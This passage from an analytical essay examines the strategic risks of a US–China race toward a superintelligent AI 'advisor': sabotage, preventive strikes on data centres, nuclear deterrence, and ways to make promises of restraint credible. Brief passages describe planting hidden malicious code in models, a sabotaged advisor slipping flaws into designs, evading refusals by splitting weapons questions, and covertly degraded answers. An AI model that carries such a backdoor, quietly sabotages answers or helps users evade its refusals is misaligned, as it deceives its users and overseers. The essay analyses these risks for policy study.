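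In this version the two states choose at the same time, so neither can promise to hold back for as long as the other does. They can make such promises if the game is repeated. Suppose it recurs every year, each state values next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's, and any sabotage leads to mutual sabotage forever after. Cooperation brings 4 a year, which is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 in total. Cheating brings 5 this year and 2 a year from then on, which is worth only 23, so neither side cheats.

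Root nevertheless finds that repetition makes the race less stable, as do "wonder weapons". The reassuring result assumes that a side that cheats will still face an equal the next year. If one act of sabotage might give it a permanent victory worth 8 a year, everything the two would have shared, cheating becomes the better choice once the chance of that victory exceeds about 31 percent. Cooperation also breaks down if both sides know which round will be the last. They will sabotage each other in that round regardless, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

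Sabotage can also lead to preemptive strikes. Suppose the two states are already sabotaging each other, with a payoff of 2 each. If one strikes first, it gets 1 and its victim gets −6. If both strike, each gets −3. Neither wants to strike if it is sure the other won't, but a state that sees more than a 25 percent chance of being struck does better by striking too. Sabotage can raise that suspicion, because malware in a power station might be meant to stop a training run or to prepare for a missile attack.

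Root's last model gives more reason for hope. It adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control, which could create conditions for cooperation. In the table, suppose that any sabotage exposes both sides to extra danger worth −2. A lone saboteur now gets 3, which is less than the 4 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage is still one too, because a state that cooperates with a saboteur gets −2, while one that sabotages in return gets 0. The game is now a trust dilemma. Shared danger dropped out of Tan's comparison, but it helps here because a state can reduce it by holding back.

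### Threatening an advisor

Hendrycks and colleagues had more powerful systems in mind than an advisor. The first step of their argument is weaker for a machine that only answers questions, because such a machine gives other states less reason to fear a loss of control. They would mainly fear its owner, so the owner's allies might not be afraid at all, and a saboteur would find it harder to claim to be protecting everyone.

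The proposed red line also fits an advisor badly. Human researchers could ask the advisor how to build a better model and run every experiment themselves. This would be slower than a full recursion, but it could still produce a large lead, and the owner could truthfully say that people were doing the research.

Outsiders can watch a data centre go up, estimate its power supply and count some of the chips, but they cannot see how people use the finished advisor. This means that once training ends, the rival can do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and MIRI's condition is no longer met. A state that wants to stop its rival from asking dangerous questions therefore has to carry out its threat before the advisor exists, when it can only guess what the system will be able to do and what its owner will ask.

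If training takes six months, spies need two months to discover it, and leaders need another month to decide what to do, then saboteurs have only three months to act before it ends.

A saboteur could not easily spare everyday AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues intend to protect, because the same model might help both doctors and missile designers. To be safe, a state would have to threaten every training run above a certain size, including those for commercial products. The rival would then have to give up much more to comply, so it would be less likely to do so and more likely to see sabotage as an attack on its whole economy.

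Covert sabotage may work unusually well against an advisor because the owner has to trust its answers. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in American models, or just claim to have. A sabotaged advisor might introduce a flaw into a submarine design that stays hidden until the submarine is at sea. Even a false claim of sabotage could make the owner recheck every important answer, though an owner under pressure might dismiss it as a bluff.

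A state that misses its chance to disrupt a rival's AI training can still sabotage the factories and test sites that a new weapon needs. Waiting until the rival builds these sites would avoid many attacks on harmless AI projects, but it would not help against codebreaking, which doesn't require them.

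## Striking first: the case for and against preventive attack

Missile strikes on data centres are near the top of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A state might skip the lower steps if it thought that hackers could not stop a rival's advisor in time. Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger of such strikes very seriously, but two RAND researchers who studied preventive attack in detail think war is unlikely.

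### What makes an attack more tempting

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether, if AGI transformed the balance of power, states would go to war to keep it for themselves or deny it to a rival. The newsletter Import AI lists their four variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well different kinds of attack would work, what those attacks would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these gains to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead.

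In the first section's worked example, the case for war depends heavily on how long the rival's lead lasts. Suppose the rival's advisor takes the other state's entire half of the prize for two years, after which the two are equal again. That loss is worth about 0.86 today, less than the loss of 1 from a war, so the state should accept it. A third year would raise it to 1.22 and make war the better choice. Leaders may find it hard to tell a short lead from a long one. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* warns that they could overreact to a passing lead, or fail to notice when economic growth is turning an early lead into a lasting one.

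Whether an attack would work depends on what the attacker hits. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues lists laboratories, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves, researchers and even investors as possible targets. The defender has to protect all of them because the attacker can choose the weakest. But destroying a data centre would cause little delay if copies of the model's weights exist elsewhere. Destroying chip factories would cause a longer delay, but many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so the attacker might lose its own supply too.

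Leaders are also more willing to fight if they expect a short war. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examines twelve shifts of power among great powers between 1860 and 1945. In most of them, the declining state fought if it planned a war of manoeuvre, which promises a quick victory, and let the shift happen if it expected a long war of attrition. Lee's sample is more informative than A. J. P. Taylor's verdict on the wars of 1848 to 1918 because it includes shifts that ended peacefully.

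Leaders may expect a missile attack on a few dozen buildings to be a quick war, and may not see a cyberattack as war at all. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would require so few resources that a state might try them even with a poor chance of success. Between nuclear powers, though, most of the harm to the attacker would come from the victim's response.

The last variable is whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. If they do, they expect a war eventually and only have to decide whether they would do better fighting now or later. Von Neumann reasoned this way about the Soviet Union in 1950. An advisor is therefore more dangerous when two states already expect to fight, for example over Taiwan.

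### Before or after the advisor arrives

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Another version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general.

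A variant of the worked example suggests why the owner might be more willing to fight, even though the state without an advisor has more to fear. Suppose the owner's chance of winning a war is 0.9 today but will fall to 0.5 once its rival has an advisor too. This drop is as large as the one from 0.5 to 0.1 in the original example. There, the declining state attacked only if war cost less than four years' worth of the prize, but the owner would accept a cost of almost eight because it is so likely to win. The owner also knows what its advisor can do, while a state that attacks earlier has to rely on a forecast.

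The American atomic monopoly is the closest historical case, and it ended without a war, partly because the United States had too few bombs for a quick victory. The owner of a superintelligent advisor would be in a similar position if the advisor had designed new weapons but nobody had built them yet.

The state that is behind may also have better options than war. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to use it better. That strategy would give China a strong reason to spy on the companies but little reason to attack them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

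### Fearon's nuclear objection

Fearon, whose model is the basis of the worked example, does not think AGI would give a nuclear power good reason to start a preventive war. In his chapter in the same collection, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, he uses "AGI" to mean everything from today's models to superintelligence, so his argument also covers a superintelligent advisor.

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the most harm on the enemy's population. Survival therefore depended on soldiers, factories and allies. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half as many people as South Korea and 7 percent as many as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. The United States has thousands more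 warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons programme.

Fearon compares the old wars between great powers to wrestling matches, in which size and strength decide the result. He compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. Since governments care so much about their own survival, even a rival with far better conventional weapons could not safely march on a nuclear power's capital.

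An advisor would change this only if its owner could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

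A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose the attacker must destroy 200 targets, and each attack has a 99 percent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 work is only 13 percent. If each attack works 99.9 percent of the time, the chance rises to 82 percent, but there is still almost one chance in five that a nuclear weapon survives. In reality the failures would probably not be independent, and one mistake about where submarines hide could spare a whole fleet. An advisor might tell its owner that the plan would work, but nobody could test that claim, and the owner could lose several cities if it were wrong.

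The target would also take countermeasures. It could build decoys, or move its submarines to large inland lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. It could also hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

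Hacking the target's weapons or their command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to bomb them or overthrow its government. The target could reduce the risk of being hacked by disconnecting its systems from outside networks and using random codes printed on paper.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to build than a perfect first strike. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and an attacker can add cheap decoys until the defender's computers can no longer track them all. Fearon also sees no reason why a government could not smuggle in small nuclear devices instead of firing missiles, since criminals smuggle huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them.

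Some of these limits apply to any AI, however intelligent. If a general tosses a coin to choose between two plans, an AI that cannot observe the toss cannot know which plan the general will follow until the orders go out. Fearon cites Edward Geist's stronger claim that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer.

Another objection to striking first is that a rival would need time to turn its advisor's ideas into military power. A design for a drone swarm is useless until someone has built factories, settled thousands of small decisions and trained soldiers to use the drones. The people involved often disagree and hide information from each other, and better ideas do not solve those problems. Fearon suspects that the country that best reorganised its defence industry would gain the most militarily, and that its success would probably depend more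 on its government and society than on its AI. This objection is especially strong when the AI is an advisor, because people have to carry out everything it proposes. The country considering a strike could also see some of the factories and tests and start preparing a response.

Fearon concludes that no lead in AGI would give its owner much power to coerce a well-armed nuclear state on matters it considered vital. He therefore sees no good case for a frantic arms race or for attacking a rival's AI programme.

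He does not claim to have ruled out every imaginable power. If a superintelligence could do anything that physics allows, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of a country's nuclear weapons. An advisor could help with ordinary blackmail by identifying vulnerable officers, but human agents would then have to approach many of them in secret, and any one of them could expose the plan by reporting it.

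### Where nuclear weapons offer less protection

Fearon's argument does not cover states without nuclear weapons. Better targeting and drones could make them easier for a rival to defeat, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Non-nuclear states therefore have more to fear from a rival's advisor, and they have fewer ways to stop it. They are also safer to attack, because a nuclear power trying to stop one from building an advisor would not have to worry about nuclear retaliation unless the state had a nuclear-armed ally willing to risk nuclear war to defend it.

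Nuclear powers could also lose disputes that matter to them but do not threaten their survival. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war over Taiwan. But he expects AGI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground while the other side watches and shoots. He also expects both sides to worry that hackers have got into their systems, which could make them less confident about any complicated operation and so less willing to start one.

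Nuclear weapons do not protect a declining state from every bad bargain, so some pressure for preventive war remains. But they make such a war much less attractive, because a nuclear power would be foolish to risk its cities to avoid moderate losses in trade or influence.

Smaller improvements in first-strike weapons could be dangerous even if they never made a disarming strike reliable. If an advisor helped its owner track submarines somewhat better, the other side would probably build more weapons, hide them in new places or allow commanders to launch them sooner. These measures would restore deterrence, but some would increase the risk of an accident. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack, which is the gunslingers' problem from the first section.

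If this is right, a state that fears a rival's advisor should spend its money on nuclear forces that can survive an attack, which would protect it whether or not the advisor proves as powerful as feared. Frelinger and Mueller recommend similar insurance against fast-changing AI weapons, to keep leaders' options open however the race goes.

### Leaders who don't share Fearon's confidence

If Mueller is right that stability depends on what leaders believe, a leader who has never heard Fearon's argument, or does not accept it, may still attack. In another chapter of the collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state might strike on incomplete information if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons.

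Brundage also doubts that the restraint of the Cold War will carry over to AI. The superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, and they invested heavily in diplomacy and in talks between their armed forces. In AI, the leading company can change within weeks, so national leaders might think they had very little time to act. Fearon's point about delay partly answers this, because the military balance cannot change as fast as a ranking of AI models. But codebreaking could give a country an advantage sooner because it needs no factories, and a frightened leader might not distinguish a lead in AI from a military lead.

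*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that leaders have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. This would make them careless about losing control of AI but also less likely to attack. According to the paper, it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Asking a computer questions looks especially harmless, so a leader would find it especially hard to justify attacking a rival's AI advisor.

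The same paper nevertheless gives the Cuban missile crisis as a reason for caution, since American leaders risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to the paper, an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The comparison with Cuba is limited because spy planes had photographed the missiles, whereas an advisor that helped human researchers might give no clear sign of its progress. President Kennedy also chose a naval blockade over the air strikes some of his advisors wanted, and a blockade cannot stop a country from running a model it already has.

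Leaders may not stay so sceptical. By December 2026, AI had found weaknesses in cryptography that governments depended on, and officials who have to replace their ciphers as a result are less likely to see powerful AI as science fiction.

As Import AI points out, people who warn about AI may make preventive attack more likely if they convince leaders that it will be immensely powerful. If they say little, they leave governments unprepared and have to hope that AI will somehow bring stability when it arrives. Fearon's work suggests that they can partly avoid this dilemma by telling leaders about AI's limits as well as its powers.

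### The uncertain years before arrival

Sarah Kreps thinks the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments do not know what their rivals can do or intend to do. In her chapter, she compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while still learning how to live with nuclear weapons. AI is harder to monitor than missiles because progress happens in private code, data and computer clusters. Companies add to the uncertainty because their timetables may not match their governments' plans.

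Kreps argues that a quick and fairly open race to AGI might be safer than a slow and secret one. She assumes governments could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, though not the full design of each system. Brundage disagrees about speed because he thinks rushed developers cut corners on safety and security.

Better information about whether a rival will get the advisor helps when leaders are alarmed, as Kreps assumes, but can do harm when they are complacent, as *Triple Risk* expects. In the worked example, under the harsher assumption about later bargaining, a state attacks if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will get the advisor. Suppose the chance is 25 percent and the state can't learn any more. It attacks every time, although three out of four attacks are unnecessary. If it could find out the truth in time, it would attack only when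 the rival was going to get the advisor, which is one time in four. If the chance is 10 percent, an uncertain state never attacks, while a state that learned the truth would attack one time in ten.

Kreps also hopes that AGI itself would calm crises once it arrived. She imagines a system very close to an advisor, which would forecast the effects of sanctions or a blockade and warn leaders how a rival might interpret their next move. Each country could run its own system, and the countries could agree on common formats and ways of testing assumptions. Rivals might then make similar forecasts and misread each other less often.

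She acknowledges problems with this idea. Such systems might repeat the same false assumptions or invent facts, and leaders might trust them too much. A state that was open about its work might also lose out to a secretive one. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems, or people who rely too heavily on their advice, escalate a conflict before any leader understands what is happening. Even though an advisor fires no weapons, it could contribute to such a war if officers followed its recommendations without thinking.

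More fundamentally, good forecasts do not solve a commitment problem, because the rising state still cannot credibly promise to remain moderate. Kreps's proposal would mainly prevent wars that begin with a misunderstanding. If only one state had the advisor, bargaining might even become harsher, because that state could learn exactly how far it could push its rival.

### Data centres as targets in the Gulf

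During its wider conflict with the United States, Iran bombed data centres belonging to Amazon in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether a state would start a war for that reason.

They do show that a commercial data centre can become a military target, and that a country much weaker than the United States can hit one owned by an American company. Data centres are large, immobile and hard to hide. An American company that puts its best models in the Gulf puts them within range of countries that would struggle to hit the American mainland.

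If an attack destroyed the chips running an advisor, the developer could restart it once it found replacements, provided it had stored the weights elsewhere. The loss of service to customers when a cloud centre is bombed is therefore a poor guide to how far an attack would set back an advisor. An attack in the middle of a training run could do more damage, depending on how recently the developer had saved its progress and where it kept the copy.

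Mueller notes that AI sites might be attacked in a war that began for other reasons. If the United States and China fought over Taiwan, either might strike the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Leaders who feared a rival's advisor would then not have to decide whether to start a war over it. They might even welcome a crisis that let them attack the advisor without looking like the aggressor. On one influential account of 1914, German leaders wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

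### Planning to stop China

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave the subject wide publicity. Its author, Jacob Stokes of CNAS, worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report examines what the United States and China might do if AGI were close or already existed, but does not predict when it will arrive.

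The report cautions that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail. AGI is becoming more important in Chinese policy, but Stokes does not think it guides Chinese developers as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. If that is correct, an American attack to stop a Chinese bid for AGI might hit a programme with other aims.

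Stokes makes nine recommendations. One is to hold an exercise on when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China develops it first. He also recommends talks with China that cover AGI, better ways to track its development, and programmes to soften its effects on society.

American companies are some months ahead, but Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough. He wants the government to study whether diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China in that case. The strikes could include attacks on Chinese data centres before AGI exists. Officials would have to decide which buildings to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of starting a general war. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National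 Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such steps.

Some headlines presented this study of options as a proposal to attack. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, has a machine-written summary that calls the recommendation "widely criticized as reckless". The study recommends an exercise, and governments rehearse many wars they hope never to fight. But the headlines had some basis, since Stokes wants officials to take the option seriously enough to prepare for it.

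William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He said bombing data centres because of how China "might or might not" use them later would be "the height of recklessness". His objection is particularly strong when the target is an advisor, because outsiders cannot see what its owner asks it.

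An exercise could be useful even to people who agree with Hartung, because officials might learn from it that they could not find every copy of the weights, or that they would probably attack harmless sites. But news of it would reach Beijing, where cautious planners might take it as a sign that the United States was preparing to attack. They could respond by moving their chips underground or planning their own strikes on American data centres.

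CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. A preventive strike makes most sense in the second phase, when the threat is fairly clear but the rival has not yet made copies of a finished model. CNAS warns that these phases may blur together if AGI does not arrive suddenly or visibly. To justify a strike on an advisor, the United States would need intelligence showing that a particular training run was about to produce one, that no usable copy existed elsewhere, and that China would use it in a way that made the risk of nuclear war worth taking. Satellite pictures might help a little with the first point, but not with the other two.

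A strike would also be hard to defend legally. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not. Brundage would allow the threat of force as a last resort against a state that had broken agreed safety rules, because that state would at least have known what was forbidden. The United States and China have not agreed on any such rules for an advisor.

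## Promising restraint and sharing the advisor

A state about to build a superintelligent advisor has good reason to stop its rival from attacking first. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to do so: defending the AI project, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring the rival.

To defend the project, the state can hide its data centres, harden them and keep spares. This can work even against a rival that believes nothing the state says. But the state has to pay for these measures in advance, and they may slow its research. Mueller notes that a state might also strike the rival's weapons before the rival can use them, at the risk of starting a major war.

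Threats may take fewer resources if the state already has strong armed forces. But the state must threaten more than the rival's AI project, because a rival that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own project to destroy the leader's. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook for a queen. Threats also do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay anonymous.

Reassurance makes peace more attractive. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which started a disastrous war out of desperation in 1941, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. But reassuring China would be difficult now, because reputations change slowly and a suspicious government can nearly always find something that confirms its suspicions. Reassurance can also conflict with defence, since a state that leaves its data centres exposed to calm its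 rival cannot fully protect them.

### A promise that has to survive success

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if powerful AI allowed it to. They recommend considering this for America's own sake, because a preventive war would do the country great harm even if it won. The promise would also have to cover private companies' models, because a rival may see them as part of American state power. Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's AlphaGo that way when it beat the best human players at the board game Go.

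Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. The first is a form of the commitment problem that Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem". The second, the "type shift problem", is that intentions change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

In their model, a rival may attack a government it trusts today because that government's intentions could change. Suppose the rival sees a chance *p* that the government will turn aggressive. Let *c* be the harm the rival would suffer from war now, and *V* the harm from losing its independence. The rival holds back only if *p* is no more than *c*/*V*. If losing its independence would be five times as harmful as war, it attacks once it sees more than a 20 percent chance of such a change.

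Even a fully trusted promise might not be enough, because it covers only the rival's survival, while Fearon's declining states fear losing later negotiations. In the first section's worked example, with a large shift in power and a war that does little damage, the rival waits only if it expects at least a third of the prize in every later year, on top of the whole prize this year. A promise not to destroy the rival does not guarantee it that much. The United States might therefore have to promise moderation over trade or Taiwan as well, which would be harder to define and require it to give up more.

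### Costs that only a promise-breaker pays

A government may be unable to prove its good faith by spending money it will never get back. Suppose dominance is worth 8 to an aggressive government and nothing to a peaceful one, and a preventive war would cost either of them 1. The peaceful government would pay up to 1 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 9, because it would also gain dominance. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the peaceful one, so paying would not show the rival that a government is peaceful.

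Paying in instalments does not help if the government must keep paying however it behaves. Patell and Guest give the example of maintaining a military base abroad. An aggressive government would accept the bills as one of the expenses of reaching dominance.

A large enough penalty for breaking the promise makes even the aggressive government keep it, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. The penalty only has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance. If the penalty is 5, the aggressive government still gains 3 by breaking its word, but if the penalty is 10, it loses 2.

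A penalty that large is hard to find. A president who publicly promised to respect other countries' sovereignty would lose some reputation by breaking that promise. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary if their country gained from it, and foreign governments might be unable to punish a country that dominated them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because Americans might prefer to lead an admired country rather than a feared one, but it would probably be too small.

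Congress could add to the penalty by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike. A consultation bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so similar wording might miss an attack with AI-designed weapons, which could need no soldiers and end much sooner. Special procedures for AI-designed weapons could also backfire by convincing a rival that such weapons were coming.

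### Deposits and hostages

The United States could instead put something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would return it only if the United States kept its promise. Unlike a loss of reputation, losing the deposit would not depend on anyone being angry. In principle, the deposit could be as large as necessary.

Economic growth could make the deposit too small. If the United States deposits 5 percent of its GDP and AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the deposit is worth only 0.5 percent of GDP. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. Growth would probably be slower with an advisor than with AI agents, because people would have to carry out the advisor's ideas, so the deposit might stay large enough for longer.

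Another difficulty is that if the United States knows when it will get the deposit back, it can wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest's most promising answer is to keep many American AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely indefinitely, so nobody would have to return them. If the United States attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to recover them by force, but it would have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time.

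Hostage chips would restrain the owner of an advisor less than they would restrain a country that relied on millions of AI agents. The owner could keep a copy of the weights at home and ask its few most important questions there. Losing the foreign chips would hurt the owner's businesses and slow its later research, but the owner would keep the answers it already had. The host country could also try to copy any weights the owner ran there. And the rival would have to believe that a small country would destroy a superpower's property during a war.

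### Weapons that fire only in defence

The United States could also try to make itself unable to attack. Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of "active shields", weapons that fire only after their sensors detect an enemy attack. In a simpler version, a missile would disable itself on entering the rival's airspace. American nuclear weapons already have locks that stop unauthorised people from firing them, but the government can still fire them.

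The rival would need to know that the locks were real and that most of the American arsenal had them. Both sides would also have reason to falsify the sensor readings. An aggressive owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and a rival could hide a real attack to keep them locked. A rule based on location is harder to cheat because the missile only has to determine its own position.

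Even a shield that worked perfectly might frighten a rival. Its owner could attack with ordinary weapons and then use the shield to stop the retaliation, which the sensors would correctly identify as incoming missiles. The shield would reassure the rival only if it were too weak to stop a large retaliatory strike, or if the owner had few other weapons.

Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar feature: if a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a rival could trigger the switch by forging evidence of an American attack, and so disarm the United States. The harsher the penalty, the more certain the Americans would want to be that nobody could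 trigger it falsely.

### Models that refuse to help

An advisor that refused to help threaten other countries would be a more direct safeguard, because an advisor can do harm only through its answers. AI companies write model specifications, which describe how a model should behave, and train the model to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding to these specifications respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter.

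They doubt this could be a guarantee. Users often find ways around refusals, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. The owner might have a secret second model, or use the first to build a successor that refuses nothing. People could also divide a weapons problem into harmless-looking questions about sonar, metals and ocean currents. An advisor that refused all of those would be much less useful to civilian scientists.

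Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two models from June 2026 that have the same weights, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of trusted partners. A government could just as easily show the world an advisor that refuses dangerous questions while using an unrestricted version itself.

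On 5 June, a US national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their tools, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A rival would therefore have good reason to doubt that the US government would accept an advisor that refused its orders.

### How much reassurance is enough

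None of these measures has to convince the other side's leader completely. If that leader sees a 25 percent chance that the rival will get an advisor first, as in the first section, the danger is above the one-in-six threshold for attack. But if the leader also sees only a 70 percent chance that the rival would exploit its advantage, the danger falls to 17.5 percent, still just enough for an attack. At 60 percent, it falls to 15 percent, and the leader waits.

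A small improvement in trust could therefore prevent a war, but only while the other doubts remain. Once the leader is sure that the rival is about to get an advisor, a 60 percent chance of exploitation is far above the threshold. This is a reason to start easy measures, such as regular talks, early, even though they would not be enough later. Patell and Guest add that if the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to hold until then.

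### Sharing the benefits

The owner could also give its rival a share in the advisor, so that the rival loses less when the owner succeeds. The table compares four ways to do this.

| What the owner shares | Can it still ask in secret? | Can it doctor what the rival gets? | Can it withdraw later? | Does sharing arm the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, such as medicines or money | Yes | Not easily | Yes | A little |
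| Equal rights to ask questions | Yes | Yes | Yes, within hours | Yes, unless it blocks military questions |
| Joint questioning | Only if it has another copy | With difficulty | Yes, if it has another copy | Little, if either side can veto questions |
| A copy of the weights | Yes, but so can the rival | Perhaps, with a hidden flaw | No, but it can withhold new versions | Yes, more than the others |

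Sharing benefits is the least risky option for the owner, which would keep control of the advisor and could go on asking it about weapons. The rival can test a new medicine or count the money it receives, so it would probably notice if the owner cheated.

The benefits might have to be large. In the worked example, a rival that sees a 25 percent chance of the advisor arriving gets 3.7 by waiting and 4 by attacking. It will wait if it expects benefits worth more than about 13 percent of the prize in every year after the advisor arrives. If the advisor is certain to arrive, the benefits have to reach a third of the prize. In Tan's racing model, removing the pressure to deploy first also takes a large share, close to half in the main example.

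Mueller thinks benefits work best if they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, because the rival then has something to lose by attacking. But the advisor's owner can also threaten to withdraw them. A country that depended on its rival's medicines or payments would have one more reason to give way in a dispute, so it might prefer to build its own advisor.

### Equal rights to ask questions

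A right to use the advisor would give the rival more than a share of the proceeds. In 2026, governments wanted this kind of access to advanced models, but American decisions that year show why a rival could not rely on it.

At a private meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to its restricted Mythos model, and the company refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report. Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Chinese officials were privately worried by August that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyberweapon.

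Britain fared better at first. Its government's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Three days later the American government issued the export control directive mentioned earlier, which ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon. To comply, the company switched off both models for all its customers.

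Anthropic believed the government was worried about what the company considered a minor way around Fable 5's safeguards. Another reported reason was that a group linked to China might have gained access, according to TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026), citing the news site Semafor. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

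A rival with the right to question the advisor would know that the owner could revoke that right within hours, most likely in a crisis, when the rival needed the advisor most. The rival would therefore still have reason to steal a copy or race to build its own.

The owner could also give the rival worse answers than the owner gets. Anthropic released Fable 5 with limits designed to weaken its answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that critics found the practice described in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The company apologised the next day and said it would make the limits visible.

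Anthropic had disclosed its restrictions, but a government that wanted to mislead its rival would hide them, and random checks might not reveal them. Anthropic expected the restrictions to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. If an advisor's owner weakened that share of its answers and the rival checked 1,000 at random, the rival would have only a 26 percent chance of checking a weakened one. It would need about 10,000 checks to raise the chance to 95 percent, and it would still have to recognise that the answer was bad. That may be possible for a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, but it may be much harder for advice on strategy.

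Even if rivals had equal rights to question a shared advisor, whoever runs its computers could read everyone's questions. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. A navy would be reluctant to ask about its own submarines on a machine that its enemy controls.

Meanwhile, the owner could secretly ask the advisor whatever it liked. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, although its parent, the Defense Department, had moved to cut off Anthropic in February. Even Axios' sources did not make clear what the agency was using the model for, and a foreign government would probably know less.

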